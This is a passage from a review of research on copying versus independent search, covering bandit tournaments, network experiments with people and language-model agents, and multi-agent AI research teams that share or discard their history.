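Copying won even though 53% of Observe moves in the first stage taught agents nothing new. It won because agents usually exploited the best arm they knew, so copiers saw arms that others had already selected. Most arms in the tournament had low payoffs and a few had high ones. If the average payoff is 1, the best of two random arms averages 1.5 and the best of five averages 2.3, while an arm found through Innovate averages 1. Copying did poorly in simulations without this selection.

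The winner also gave old information less weight. If an arm paid w when the agent last had news of it, i rounds ago, and payoffs change with probability p per round, its expected payoff now is

w(1 − p)ⁱ + w̄[1 − (1 − p)ⁱ]

where w̄ is the average payoff of all arms. With p = 5% and w̄ = 1, an arm that paid 10 twenty rounds ago has an expected payoff of only 4.2. The effect is similar to pheromone evaporation, but here the reader discounts the trace instead of waiting for it to fade.

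The tournament is compatible with Rogers's paradox because it scored a strategy by its share of the population, not by how well the population did. Strategies that did well in competition tended to earn less when everyone used them. A group that only copies doesn't deliberately look for new arms, but copying errors sometimes introduced an arm that nobody had been using, which kept the pure copiers' payoffs up. Laland, one of the organizers, described such strategies to Science News as "kind of parasitic". When all finalists competed together, their average payoff was lower than what some lower-ranked strategies earned on their own.

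The two results differ on whether searchers survive. Rogers's model predicts a stable mix of searchers and copiers, but when Rendell and colleagues matched discountmachine against its Innovate-only version, the searchers established themselves only if each payoff had a 50% chance of changing every round.

### Ten agents and 25 arms

According to *Social learning and exploration–exploitation dilemma in decision-making*, the evidence is mixed on whether people search less when they can watch others. Jha, Kleiman-Weiner and Jaques (2026) tested this question with language models in *From Solo to Social Learning*. Ten agents played a bandit with 25 arms for 100 rounds, each earning rewards only from its own pulls. Before pulling, an agent could look at one peer's last arm and payoff. Each agent had 4,096 tokens per round for all its reasoning, including reasoning about whom to watch. Unused tokens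 expired, and an agent that ran out before pulling an arm earned nothing. Solo groups played the same game without seeing their peers.

To check that watching peers could help, the researchers also ran a simple program that used the UCB rule twice, first to decide whom to watch and then to choose an arm. Over 100 rounds, it earned about 26 more reward units per agent than a UCB program that worked alone, mainly because it found good arms sooner. The average arm gave 1 unit per pull.

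The table shows how much better or worse language models did when they could watch peers. The matched-cost column compares groups after they used the same total number of tokens.

| Model | Reward per round at matched cost | Total reward | Reward per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | +0.14 | +1.5% | −30% |
| Ministral-3-14B | +0.37 | +4.0% | −42% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | −1.24 | −20.7% | −52% |

Of these differences, only GPT-OSS's lower reward per token was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. With eight runs per condition, the experiment could easily have missed a small benefit. It could reliably detect a matched-cost gain for Qwen or Ministral only if the gain was at least about 1.1 units per round, roughly four times the UCB program's average gain. The models are also small, so these results may not apply to the strongest models of late 2026.

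### Good copies, but less search

In 93% of the cases where the comparison was possible, the arm a GPT-OSS agent copied was better than the best arm it had found on its own, so the agents did not fail by copying bad arms. But as a group they tried fewer arms than a group of agents working alone.

These findings are consistent because an agent benefits from copying any arm better than its own best, but the group can do no better than the best arm anyone has found. With payoffs like those in this game, the best of ten random arms yields 2.9 on average and the best of all 25 yields 3.8. An agent whose own best arm yields 1 gains a lot by copying a peer's arm that yields 2.9, but if every agent does this, none finds the arm that yields 3.8. The 93% figure is also less impressive than it looks, because an agent that copies early has made few discoveries of its own to compare against.

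Searching less does not always lower rewards. In a version of the bandit game with practically unlimited arms, all three models discovered fewer arms when they could watch peers, but GPT-OSS's average reward rose by 0.82 units per round, though that estimate is uncertain (standard error 0.47).

Some agents also used too many tokens deciding whether to watch a peer and which one to watch. Qwen agents completed a pull in 81% of rounds when they could see peers, compared with 98% when they could not.

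Jha and colleagues tried to fix each problem separately and applied each fix to solo groups too. To protect the final choice, they reserved half of each agent's tokens for pulling an arm. This raised the share of rounds in which Qwen's social agents completed a pull by about 20 percentage points. To force more search, they stopped agents from watching peers in a random 15% of turns and made them pull an arm they had neither tried nor seen. GPT-OSS groups then used a wider range of arms.

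Neither change made social groups reliably better than solo groups. Forced search raised Ministral's reward by 1.03 units per round in solo groups but by only 0.33 in social groups, where agents also failed more often than before to complete a pull. Combining the two changes might work better, as might limiting each agent to a few neighbors, which could keep more arms in use. But agents would still have to judge when a peer's result is worth more than searching again themselves.

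In another experiment, access to peers helped by spreading existing procedures, but it did not help agents choose among them. Agents scheduled jobs using one of eight written procedures. At first, solo agents had only their initial procedure, while social agents could get better ones from peers and did better. Most of that advantage disappeared once solo agents could also get all eight procedures.

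### Agents that copy and revise skill files

Agents can improve a written procedure but not a bandit arm, so Jha and colleagues gave them skill files, which are instructions an agent reads before a task. One agent could copy another's file, improve it and pass it on, so each discovery became the starting point for the next.

Groups of five agents began with the same file and worked for 49 rounds on IFBench, a test in which every answer must satisfy several constraints that a program can check. In each round, an agent could revise a file, test one again, change nothing or copy the file that a peer had last used, along with its score. The program OpenEvolve wrote the revisions and scored each one on 100 training questions. The researchers used 200 new questions to measure how often an answer satisfied every constraint. They ran six groups per condition with each of two models. The table shows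 the difference between groups that could copy and groups that could not.

| Social minus solo | GPT-OSS-120B | GLM-5.3-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy during learning | +0.19 points | +1.31 points |
| Final accuracy | −0.58 points | +0.95 points |
| Accuracy at matched cost | +0.14 points | +0.98 points |
| Tokens spent on learning | −17.3 million | −1.7 million |

GLM agents found useful skills sooner when they could copy, but solo agents had nearly caught up by the end. The evidence for faster learning is moderate. The groups that could copy started slightly ahead, and without that head start their advantage falls to 1.03 points, with a standard error of 0.75.

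GPT-OSS agents used about a third fewer tokens but did not learn faster. They copied a file in 36% of rounds, compared with 8% for GLM, often instead of revising one themselves. Part of the token saving came from the experiment's design, which required a test on 100 questions for a new revision but not for a copied file.

Neither model had a statistically significant advantage at matched cost. Jha and colleagues use an example of two students to explain why token savings alone are not enough. One studies alone and scores 80% after five hours and 82% after ten. The other learns from a friend, scores 80% after five hours and stops. Both had learned equally well after five hours, but dividing scores by hours makes the second student look almost twice as efficient because that student skipped the later hours, which added little.

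### Many skills from a few first revisions

The agents built on one another's work. At the end, 83% of the skills in use in GPT-OSS groups and 57% in GLM groups came from a revision that one agent had made, another had copied, and an agent had then revised again. But few of the original ideas survived. The five final skills in a GPT-OSS group traced back to an average of one first revision of the starting file, and those in a GLM group to 2.3. In solo groups the number was about five, or one per agent.

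This is a diversity collapse in ancestry, although skills with a common ancestor may still differ. The collapse had no clear effect on final accuracy within 49 rounds. All the agents trained on the same questions, so a skill that suited one was likely to suit the rest. Relying on one early revision might have done more harm if their tasks had differed.

The timing of copying also mattered. In a separate test, every agent had to copy exactly four times, either within the first ten rounds or once in each quarter of the run. GLM groups that spread out their copying finished 2.4 points above those that copied early and 3.0 points above solo groups. When copying was spread out, 96% of the copied files differed from the starting file, compared with 79% when it was early. Spreading it out gave peers time to produce something worth copying, much as the urn game goes better when the first few agents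 guess independently. GPT-OSS showed a similar but smaller difference that could be chance. The test fixed the number of copies but not the total tokens, so it doesn't show that spreading out copying helps when token use is equal.

Both models often copied from the peers at the top of the list, whose scores were no better than the others'. The order never changed, so the agents may have favored either the position or those particular peers.

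In one experiment, a program rather than the model decided whether an agent should revise its own skill or copy a peer's, using either UCB or a random choice. Both rules used 76–78% fewer learning tokens than OpenEvolve without copying, and final accuracy stayed within about one point. At matched cost, the random rule beat OpenEvolve by 1.6 points with GLM. This was the only one of four such comparisons to reach statistical significance, before any correction for multiple comparisons. UCB had no clear advantage over random choice, possibly because copying had spread the same few high-scoring skills through the group and left little difference between peers.

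## Searching a hidden landscape through a network of neighbors

When agents copy one another's discoveries, the group may try fewer options, as happened in the bandit games. Letting each agent see only a few others might help, because discoveries would spread more slowly and more ideas would stay in use. Researchers have disagreed for almost twenty years about whether this works. Slow networks did better on hard problems in simulations published in 2007, but fast ones did better in a 2012 experiment with people. In *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments*, He, Kuhlman and Deng (2026) repeated that experiment with language models and found that the network mattered much less than where the agents began their search.

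### Why slow news can help

Researchers often picture a search problem as a landscape in which each position is a possible solution and its height is that solution's quality. If there is only one hill, an agent can reach the top by always stepping upward. On a rugged landscape with many hills, the same method can leave the agent on top of a small one.

In *The Parable of the Hare and the Tortoise*, Lazer and Friedman simulated agents on such problems, with the less successful copying the more successful. On complex problems, networks that spread information quickly did better at first but worse in the long run, because agents soon gathered on the best hill anyone had found and few kept looking for a higher one. In slower networks, agents in different parts of the network kept climbing different hills for longer.

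In *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities*, Zollman (2007) reached a similar conclusion about scientists. In his example, four medical researchers can use an old treatment, whose success rate they know, or a new one that might be better or worse. They put the probability that the new treatment is better at 33%, 49%, 51% and 66%. Each uses the treatment that seems more promising, so only the two above 50%, C and D, test the new one.

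Suppose the new treatment is better, but both tests come out slightly against it. Each result had a 40% chance if the new treatment is better and a 60% chance if it is worse, so it multiplies the odds on the new treatment by 2/3. If everyone sees both results, the odds fall to 4/9 of what they were. Even D, the most optimistic of the four, then gives the new treatment only a 46% chance. All four go back to the old treatment, which produces no evidence about the new one, so they never discover their mistake. This happens 16% of the time when the new treatment is better (0.4 × 0.4).

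If D had not seen C's result, D would still have put the probability at about 56% and run another test. The researchers go wrong because they all respond to the same bad luck at once, and then nobody produces new evidence. This is not an information cascade, because the researchers see one another's results.

Zollman simulated larger groups in three networks: a ring, in which each researcher sees two others; a wheel, which is a ring with one member whom everyone sees; and a complete network, in which everyone sees everyone. Researchers in the ring found the better treatment most often and those in the complete network least often, but those in the complete network were much faster. He then tested every possible network of up to six researchers. Groups of six succeeded in roughly 80–90% of runs whatever their network, but their average time to success ranged from a few hundred rounds to more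 than a thousand, so a slightly more reliable network could take much longer to succeed.

The simulations also showed why sparse networks were more reliable. When only one researcher was still testing the new treatment, a highly connected group of six was almost three times as likely as a sparse one to stop testing it altogether in the next round. But this advantage depends on the problem. Zollman notes in a later survey, *Beliefs and Social Networks* (2025), that diversity brings little benefit on easy problems, which individuals are likely to solve on their own.

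### People did better with fast news

Mason and Watts tested the prediction in 2012 with groups of 16 people searching a two-dimensional map for the point with the highest payoff. In each of 15 rounds, everyone chose a point and learned its payoff, then saw the choices and payoffs of three neighbors. The researchers used eight networks. Everyone had three neighbors in each, but the average number of links separating two people (the average path length) ranged from 2.20 to 3.87.

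Groups with shorter average path lengths earned more, even on complex landscapes. In the 232 games that He and colleagues reanalyzed, payoffs, on a scale from 0 to 100, were 4.65 points lower for each additional link in average path length. This relationship is statistically significant if each game counts as a separate observation (p = 0.010), but not significant at the usual threshold if the games are averaged into one result for each of the eight networks (p = 0.082).

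According to He and colleagues, Mason and Watts attributed the conflict with the simulations to their participants' partial and imprecise copying, which Lazer and Friedman's simulation had not included. Someone who aims for a neighbor's point but lands a few steps away benefits from the neighbor's discovery and also tests a new point. If enough people do this, a fast network can spread discoveries without bringing everyone to the same point.

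Whom agents copy also matters. Barkoczi and Galesic (2016), in *Social learning strategies modify the effect of network structure on group performance*, obtained both results in simulations by changing only the copying rule. Fast networks did better when agents copied the most common solution among their contacts, and slow networks did better when agents copied the most successful contact. This is probably because a new discovery starts out rare, so agents that copy the most common solution don't all adopt it at once and have less need for a slow network.

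Fast networks don't always do better in experiments with people either. In the data-science contests in *Impact of network structure on collective learning*, groups with slow networks did better in every trial. Imprecise copying may do more harm in data science than on a map, because neighboring points on a map usually have similar payoffs, while a small change to a statistical model can ruin it.

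### Sixteen language models on the same map

He and colleagues used the eight original networks and a grid of 101 by 101 cells. They made 60 new landscapes at three levels of difficulty. Each had one summit worth 100 points, and the harder ones also had three or eight lower peaks worth at most 85. About 20% of cells were worth at least 80 points on the easiest landscapes, compared with about 5% on the hardest.

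Each language-model agent was a separate copy of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. In every round, it read all its own earlier choices and payoffs and those of its three neighbors, and it tried to maximize its own total payoff. An agent could learn about more distant agents only when a neighbor's choices reflected what that neighbor had seen. In one condition, agents received only these instructions. In the other, an extra sentence in the first-round prompt told them to choose "uniformly at random from the grid".

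For comparison, the researchers built two Bayesian search programs that received the same observations. Both estimate the payoff μ of every untested cell and the uncertainty σ of that estimate. One program uses the UCB rule from the bandit games and picks the cell with the highest μ + κσ, where κ sets how much uncertainty counts in a cell's favor. The other picks the cell with the highest expected improvement over f*, the best payoff seen so far:

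EI = (μ − f*)Φ(z) + σφ(z), with z = (μ − f*)/σ

Here φ is the bell curve of the normal distribution and Φ is the area under it to the left of z. Suppose the best payoff so far is 80. A cell next to it has an estimate of 81 with an uncertainty of 2, and a cell in an unexplored corner has an estimate of 60 with an uncertainty of 25. The expected improvement is 1.4 points for the near cell and 3.0 for the far one, so the program explores the corner even though it expects a lower payoff there. (The calculation leaves out the cap of 100 points, which lowers the second figure to about 2.4.)

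A fifth kind of agent chose at random in every round. Running all five kinds on eight networks and 60 landscapes made 2,400 games, in addition to the 232 human games. Ranges in the table cover the three levels of difficulty. The last column gives the change in average payoff over the whole game for each additional link of average path length.

| Agents | Average payoff in round 15 | Games in which someone found 99 or more | Effect of longer paths |
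|---|---|---|---|
| Language model, default | 84–91 | 25–54% | −0.41 (not significant) |
| Language model, random first choice | 93–97 | 62–76% | −1.37 |
| Bayesian, UCB | 97–100 | 91–99% | −0.99 |
| Bayesian, expected improvement | 97–100 | 91–99% | −1.26 |
| Random choice | 39–47 | 11% on average | Not reported |

Shorter paths helped every kind of learning agent except the default language models. The effect was small. For language models with a random first choice, the fitted difference between the fastest and slowest networks was about 2.3 points. This difference came from the early rounds, and by round 15 the network had no detectable effect.

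Slow networks had no advantage on the harder landscapes, contrary to Lazer and Friedman's prediction. But this was a fairly weak test of their idea. Lazer and Friedman compared a complete network with a sparse one, whereas all eight networks in this study were sparse. The Bayesian programs also found the summit in more than 90% of games, so even the hardest landscapes may have been too easy for diversity to matter much. Finally, a payoff averaged over 15 rounds rewards an early lead, which fast networks were expected to provide.

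The experiment had no groups of language models that searched without seeing their neighbors, so it can't show whether sharing did better than 16 independent agents would have with the same number of tokens.

### Agreement before anyone could copy

In the default condition, 7,677 of 7,680 first choices were the exact center of the grid. The agents had no traces to read in the first round, so this was same-model agreement rather than copying.

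For a single agent, the center is a reasonable place to start, since no cell is very far from it. For a group it wastes nearly the whole first round, because 16 agents learn the payoff of one cell. On the hardest landscapes, a randomly chosen cell has about a 5% chance of paying 80 or more. If 16 agents choose independently, the chance that at least one of them finds such a cell is

1 − 0.95¹⁶ = 56%

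The shared start also explains why the network made so little difference to default agents. In the second round, an agent read four histories that all contained the same cell and the same payoff, so it learned nothing new from its neighbors, however short the paths between agents were.

The extra sentence in the first-round prompt raised the average payoff by 9.44 points over the whole game and by 6.53 points in the final round. The estimated difference between the best and worst networks was less than 3 points for every kind of artificial agent, less than a third of the sentence's effect over the whole game. Researchers can likewise vary the starting directions of AI research agents.

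The prompt told default agents that they were part of a network, but not to coordinate. He and colleagues suggest that the model didn't consider where the other agents would start, but say it may simply favor midpoints.

### Copying afterward

The agents started at random but still converged later. He and colleagues counted a choice as copying if it was within three cells of any neighbor's choice in the previous round. They also measured the average distance between all pairs of agents, which would be about 52 cells if everyone chose at random.

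| Agents | Choices counted as copying, rounds 2–15 | Average distance in round 15 | Correlation between copying and payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 54% | 10 cells | 0.69 |
| Language model, default | 77% | 2–3 cells | 0.25 |
| Language model, random first choice | 86% | 2–3 cells | 0.42 |
| Bayesian programs | 74–75% | 2–3 cells | 0.87–0.90 |

Agents with a random first choice started at least 42 cells apart on average, about as far as people did (43), but ended much closer together. They also copied more than default agents. The extra sentence removed the initial agreement without reducing later copying. It helped because the agents had more discoveries to copy.

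These copying rates probably overstate how often agents imitated one another. If an agent and its neighbor are already on the same hill and both stay there, every later round counts as copying for both. This overcounting affected default agents from the start, because an agent that stayed near the center in round 2 counted as copying its neighbors even though it had picked that spot without seeing them.

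The Bayesian programs ended as close together as the default language models did, but usually near the summit. In 46–75% of their games, the language models lost their diversity before any of them had found a cell worth 99 or more.

He and colleagues interpret the weak correlation between copying and payoff as a sign that language models gave too little weight to payoff when choosing which positions to copy. If so, this would be a serious weakness, because *Payoff selectivity drives collective intelligence during dynamic resource tracking in humans* identifies selective copying of successful people as the main reason that groups do well in a spatial search.

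But the correlation doesn't show which neighbors the agents copied. Bayesian groups usually found the summit, where agents that stayed close to their neighbors earned nearly 100 points per round. Language-model groups more often gathered on lower ground, where staying close earned fewer points, so their correlation would be weaker even if every agent had copied its most successful neighbor. A better test would be to check, for each move toward a neighbor, whether that neighbor had the highest payoff the agent could see.

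All the language-model results come from gpt-oss-120b, with one basic prompt and a medium amount of reasoning. That model is far behind the best models of late 2026, which might spread out without being told to. The comparison with people is also limited. The original landscapes are not publicly available, so the researchers could compare how much people and models copied and whether shorter paths helped them, but not how many points they earned.

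### Changing when agents meet

A group can also preserve diversity by changing when its members see one another's work. Bernstein, Shore and Lazer (2018), in *How intermittent breaks in interaction improve collective intelligence*, gave groups of three people the traveling salesman problem, the same task that Dorigo gave his artificial ants. Members saw one another's solutions all the time in some groups, at intervals in others, and never in the rest.

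Constant contact raised the average quality of solutions but reduced exploration. Groups with intermittent contact found the best route about as often as people working alone, and their average solution was about as good as that of groups in constant contact. Solutions improved most in rounds when people saw one another's work after a period apart. The GLM agents with skill files likewise did better when they spread out their copying.

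In an experiment by Derex and Boyd (2016), described in *Collective minds*, groups of six people tried to discover virtual chemical compounds at three levels, with the higher levels building on the lower ones. Some groups worked all together, while others split into three pairs and swapped partners twice. The groups that split into pairs reached higher levels. *The emergence of collective knowledge and cumulative culture* attributes such results to separate groups developing different solutions that people can later combine. This works best with a moderate number of links, because these differences never arise when there are too many and nobody combines them when there are too few.

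This benefit depends on a task where two partial solutions can be combined into a better one. On He and colleagues' grid, two agents on different hills can't merge their positions into a higher one. Even for tasks that reward combination, *Social network architecture and the tempo of cumulative cultural evolution* found in later simulations that no network was best under all conditions. The best network in one setting could be the worst in another, and chance affected the outcome as much as the network did.

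Timing can matter more than the number of links. In the simulations in *Copy or collaborate?* (2025), agents either copy a better solution or collaborate, using their different perspectives to find solutions they would otherwise miss. Groups that only copied did better with slow networks, but they often did worse than the same individuals working independently. When groups collaborated for at least one of ten rounds and copied in the rest, a complete network beat a simple line of agents on both the best and the average solution, so fast copying was an advantage once the group had explored.

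Nobody has tried intermittent contact with language models on the Mason–Watts task. In a simple version, agents would search alone for the first few rounds and then see their neighbors' full histories. The extra sentence in He and colleagues' prompt provided only one round of independent search, and a longer period might let agents explore several hills before they converge. It would also lower their payoffs in the early rounds, because agents that had found nothing good could not yet move to a better location found by a neighbor.

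Separation may also preserve less exploration among agents that keep files. Bernstein and colleagues found that letting people save their own best solutions and reload them later raised average performance and reduced exploration, much as constant contact did. An AI agent that opens its best program at the start of every session could keep refining one design, even if it never sees another agent's work.

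## Teams of AI researchers that share findings

An AI research agent proposes a method, runs an experiment, reads the score and tries again, often for days. In the experiment mentioned earlier, which Wen and colleagues published in April 2026, nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 shared a forum and a store of code. They worked on how to train a strong model when the only available teacher is a weaker one, which is an open problem in AI safety.

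An outside server scored each method. A score of 0 meant the strong model did no better than its weak teacher, and a score of 1 meant it did as well as if it had learned from the correct answers.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, with 800 hours of combined work, for about $18,000. They could submit answers to the server as often as they liked, so part of that score may come from picking methods that happened to suit the test. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the study, the best method also scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding. The second-best scored 0.75 on mathematics but worsened performance on coding.

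In the team that reached 0.97, each agent had a different and deliberately vague starting direction. One direction, for example, was to use tools for studying a model's internal workings, and another was to give some training examples more weight. Wen and colleagues also ran a team of nine agents with identical prompts. It improved more slowly and finished with a lower score, although Anthropic reports that it still reached almost triple the human score.

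In the team with identical prompts, the variety of methods also fell quickly, as measured by entropy over the eleven families of method. The agents concentrated on a few families, such as self-training, in which a model learns from its own answers. Distinct starting directions largely prevented this in the other team.

The collapse looks like herding through the forum, but it may instead have happened because agents running the same model independently favored the same ideas. Wen and colleagues report no team without the forum, so its effect can't be isolated. In a separate trial, Claude wrote a large pool of research ideas before any experiments began, and that pool also leaned heavily toward self-training.

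Wen and colleagues also studied only one team of each kind. They estimated the uncertainty in the entropy by resampling individual agents, which doesn't show how much a second team of the same kind might have differed from the first.

### Teams without a forum

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, a follow-up study by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, compared teams with and without a forum. Each team had five Claude Opus 4.8 agents, which trained small models to behave better. In one task, the agents tried to stop a model from giving in to users' mistaken beliefs. A method's score was the share of the gap between the untrained model and perfect behavior that it closed, combined over several tests. After 150 scored methods, the team with a forum had closed 23.3% of the gap and the team without one had closed 17.1%. Each figure comes from a single run, and repeated runs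 under the same conditions differed by more than these two did, so the forum's benefit is uncertain.

Chen and colleagues tested starting directions more thoroughly, with seven teams of five agents in each of three conditions. Every team had to make a model resist jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make it comply with harmful requests. In the first condition, each agent on a team received a different idea from human researchers. In the second, all five agents received the same idea, and in the third they received none.

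Early on, the entropy was 1.9 bits for teams with five human ideas and 1.5 bits for teams with one, out of a maximum of 3 bits for eight families of method. This difference disappeared within about 20 methods. In the second half of the run, all three kinds of team were near 0.4 bits, or an effective 1.3 families. The teams without human ideas finished slightly ahead, but within the margin of error.

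This result conflicts with the earlier study, in which distinct starts helped. Chen and colleagues gave their agents specific ideas instead of vague directions, and all the agents read the same survey of earlier research, which may have made them converge again. The earlier benefit could also be partly luck, since that study ran only one team per condition.

On most of the ten problems Chen and colleagues studied, the agents kept to one main training method throughout. On two, jailbreaks and overconfident answers, they converged on one method but switched to another partway through, once it had scored better.

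*Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* provides stronger evidence that sharing can help. Agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6 played 25 games from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark in which agents must work out the rules themselves. Teams of five that shared a log solved 8.0% of games on average, compared with 2.2% for the best of five independent agents. The teams used about twice as many tokens, but this did not account for their advantage, because it took 33 independent agents to match their success rate, and together those agents used 4.9 times as many tokens as a team.

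Independent agents did better than teams at budgets below about 400,000 output tokens per agent, where coordination hurt the teams more than it helped. All the teams' successes came from four of the 25 games. 65% of teams finished one of these games, which no agent finished in 64 solo attempts.

The games have levels, so clearing a level immediately proves that a discovery works. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks with less reliable feedback along the way, teams of two did no better than two independent agents. The teams' instructions also protected variety by requiring agents to claim distinct approaches, adopt a teammate's approach only if it was clearly better, and keep at least one variation of their own. The experiment doesn't show how a team would do without these rules.

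### Four agents and one dataset

In *Athanor*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave four Claude Opus 5.5 agents 104 hours to turn a raw language model into a general assistant. The agents raised its average score on six kinds of task from 15.9 to 67.3. The developer's own assistant version of the model scored 66.5. On a second set of tests that the agents never saw, the agents' version scored 48.2 and the developer's scored 47.9.

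Within the first hour, all four agents chose the same public collection of reasoning examples as their main training data. It made up 76–87% of the rows that each agent took from public datasets. The agents looked at only 43 of the 447 available datasets and never ran a controlled comparison between their first choice and another source.

Some agents may have copied the choice, since they could read one another's files from the start and did so 37 times in the first 16 hours. They may also have chosen alike because they run on the same model. Zhou and colleagues did not test a team without sharing, so the cause remains unclear.

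Sharing increased sharply after nearly 16 hours, when the operator told the agents that the final result would be the team's best model. The first agent fetched a teammate's model 56 seconds later.

One useful method then spread quickly. Most of the tests required models to always choose the most likely next word, and Agent 3 had found that its model often got stuck repeating itself when it did so. Agent 3 therefore had the model produce a quarter of its practice answers this way, so that training would penalize the loops. On a small set of test questions, the number of loops fell from 86 to 18. With this change and a new set of training problems, the model's main score rose from 49.7 to 57.3. Agent 3 posted the diagnosis and the code, and its teammates adopted the change within hours. They had good reason to, because they could see why it worked and test it themselves.

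The agents also combined their models by averaging the models' weights. From hour 21 on, every new best model was either such an average or a descendant of one. The best model that any agent trained alone scored 61.7, while averages across agents reached 65.5.

But the models being averaged became increasingly similar. At hour 36, Agent 3 noticed that they all depended on the same examples, so it trained a new model on other data to add variety. The new model's score stayed near 55, while the team's best was near 62. Combining the two lowered the score on logic problems, so Agent 3 dropped the new model. The team also dropped a second alternative. Each alternative had received only one round of experiments, while the main line had gone through several stages of improvement. By the fourth day, all four agents were refining and merging variants of one model.

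The team's best score reached 60 within the first day and rose by only about seven points over the next three days. The last six points cost about $8,000 of the $11,800 total. A higher score was possible, since another model of the same size from the same developer scored 80.5. But the developer used larger models to help build its small ones, and the agents could not. Zhou and colleagues suggest that progress slowed because every merge combined close relatives. But scores also usually get harder to improve as they rise, and a single campaign cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

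### Narrowing without contact

Agents can also get stuck on an idea without seeing anyone else's work. *Fork-and-Flush* describes eight agents that worked separately on the same programming problem. Each eventually stopped improving, and their final scores ranged from 68.3 to 100.

To compare the agents' approaches, the researchers had a language model take the submitted programs in threes and judge which of two was more like the third. They used these judgments to draw maps that place similar programs close together. Across five problems, the maps matched an average of 85% of the judgments that were not used to draw them. Each agent's programs mostly stayed in one area, and the researchers divided the areas into five "idea basins".

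With eight agents and five basins, some agents must have settled in the same basin, although they had no way to copy one another. The number five means little, because the user of the grouping method chooses how many groups it produces. An agent's later programs stayed close to its earlier ones, which is a more useful finding. An agent's own files and conversation history can apparently narrow its search much as a teammate's results might.

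The proposed remedy starts with four separate agents and keeps the one with the best score. This leader works alone until the run has used a third of its budget. Four new agents then continue from copies of the leader's files, but without its conversation history, and the best of them becomes the new leader. This step repeats at two-thirds of the budget.

The researchers tested this on 13 tasks with equal budgets and converted the scores to a common scale from 0 to 1. The method averaged 0.78, compared with 0.54 for the best of four independent runs and 0.47 for one long run. On 11 of the tasks, they also tested the method's two parts separately. One long run scored 0.45, clearing the history alone raised this to 0.55, and using several branches with their histories intact raised it to 0.57. Doing both gave 0.71.

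Clearing an agent's history only sometimes leads to a new idea. In one run on a problem of packing shapes into a rectangle, three of the four new agents barely changed the leader's program. The fourth made a change about 43 times as large as a typical step on the map, and the run finished with a score of 93.9, compared with a median of 84.6 for single runs. Without several attempts and a reliable score to choose between them, the run would probably not have improved.

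Repeated attempts help most when their results vary. In tests of three Qwen models on logic problems of increasing size, results varied most when a model scored about halfway between random guessing and a strong conventional solver. They hardly varied when the problem was trivial or far too hard, so extra runs would have added little.

### A team that deletes its history

Tan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting*, went further and deleted the files as well. Four agents work in parallel and can see one another's programs and scores. At set points, the system deletes every conversation, every score and every program except the team's best, and all four agents start again from that program. This removes all traces but one at once, whereas evaporation on an ant trail weakens every trace gradually.

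Tan and colleagues compared this team with a single agent and with four agents that could not see one another's work. All the agents ran DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Each setup had a total budget of $40 per run for the chip program and $20 for the other tasks. The team deleted its history three times per run. The table gives averages and standard deviations over three runs.

| Task | One agent | Four isolated agents | Team that forgets |
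|---|---|---|---|
| Rectangle-drawing contest, thousands of points (higher is better) | 795 ± 210 | 964 ± 57 | 1,103 ± 50 |
| Program for a simulated chip, clock cycles (lower is better) | 1,426 ± 197 | 1,220 ± 44 | 1,097 ± 18 |
| Moving through a grid, points (higher is better) | 64.0 ± 6.2 | 70.2 ± 1.1 | 80.8 ± 2.9 |
| Training a small language model, prediction error in bits per byte (lower is better) | 0.980 ± 0.003 | 0.980 ± 0.001 | 0.961 ± 0.012 |

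The team did best on all four tasks. On average, its results were 10% better than those of the isolated agents and 22% better than those of the single agent.

The team both shared its work and deleted its history, while the isolated agents did neither. No team in the comparison shared for the whole budget without deleting its history, so the two effects can't be fully separated. The scores before the first deletion give some idea of what sharing did alone. At equal spending, the team was then 13% ahead of the isolated agents on the grid task but slightly behind them on the rectangle task.

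The agents' behavior suggests why a fresh start helped. On the rectangle task, the team's typical edit shrank from about 150 lines to 30 before the first deletion, and its reasoning per proposal fell from about 28,000 tokens to 7,000. Both rose again afterward. On the chip task, single agents ended 532 of 763 turns without proposing a new program, usually because they had decided no further progress was possible. One called 1,710 cycles "the practical limit" but later reached 1,644, and the best team reached 1,077.

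One run on the chip task shows how forgetting and sharing can work together. The team had stalled at 1,201 cycles. After a deletion, one agent tried a very different way of reading data. Its first attempt was slower, at 1,409 cycles, and its second only matched the old result. The agent then read a teammate's changes, borrowed a small trick and reached 1,136 cycles.

### Does forgetting help teams more?

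In a further test on the rectangle task, Tan and colleagues continued one stalled run of each setup in two ways, with the agents keeping either their history or only the best program. Each agent made 30 more proposals, and the researchers repeated each continuation three times. The last column is the starting score multiplied by the average gain.

| Setup | Starting score | Gain with history | Gain after forgetting | Score after forgetting |
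|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 880,753 | 1.6% ± 0.2 | 4.5% ± 2.1 | about 920,000 |
| Four isolated agents | 984,380 | 1.9% ± 1.5 | 7.0% ± 3.3 | about 1,053,000 |
| Team of four | 951,931 | 1.4% ± 1.3 | 9.2% ± 6.9 | about 1,040,000 |

Forgetting gave a larger average gain in all three setups, which is fairly good evidence that it helped, at least on this task. It also cost little more than half as much in each setup, because agents with short histories have less text to process.

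Tan and colleagues also conclude that forgetting works best with a team, but their test doesn't establish this. The team gained 2.2 percentage points more than the isolated agents, with a standard error of about 4.4 points. The team also started with a lower score, so it may have had more room to improve, and its average was still lower than the isolated agents' at the end.

Forgetting has drawbacks that these experiments do not measure directly. All four agents restart from the same program, so they all inherit any flaw in its basic design. They also lose the record of what failed, so they may repeat old mistakes.

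### Sharing less than everything

Sharing only failures is one way to keep a record of them without steering everyone toward the same idea. Au, Acherjee and colleagues (2026), in *Recovering Wasted Compute in Autoresearch Agents*, studied two programs, AIDE and ML-Master, that explore many versions of a data-analysis program as branches of a tree. The original programs did not share information about crashed commands between branches. Au and colleagues added a shared list of commands that fail and replacements that work, and included it in every new attempt.

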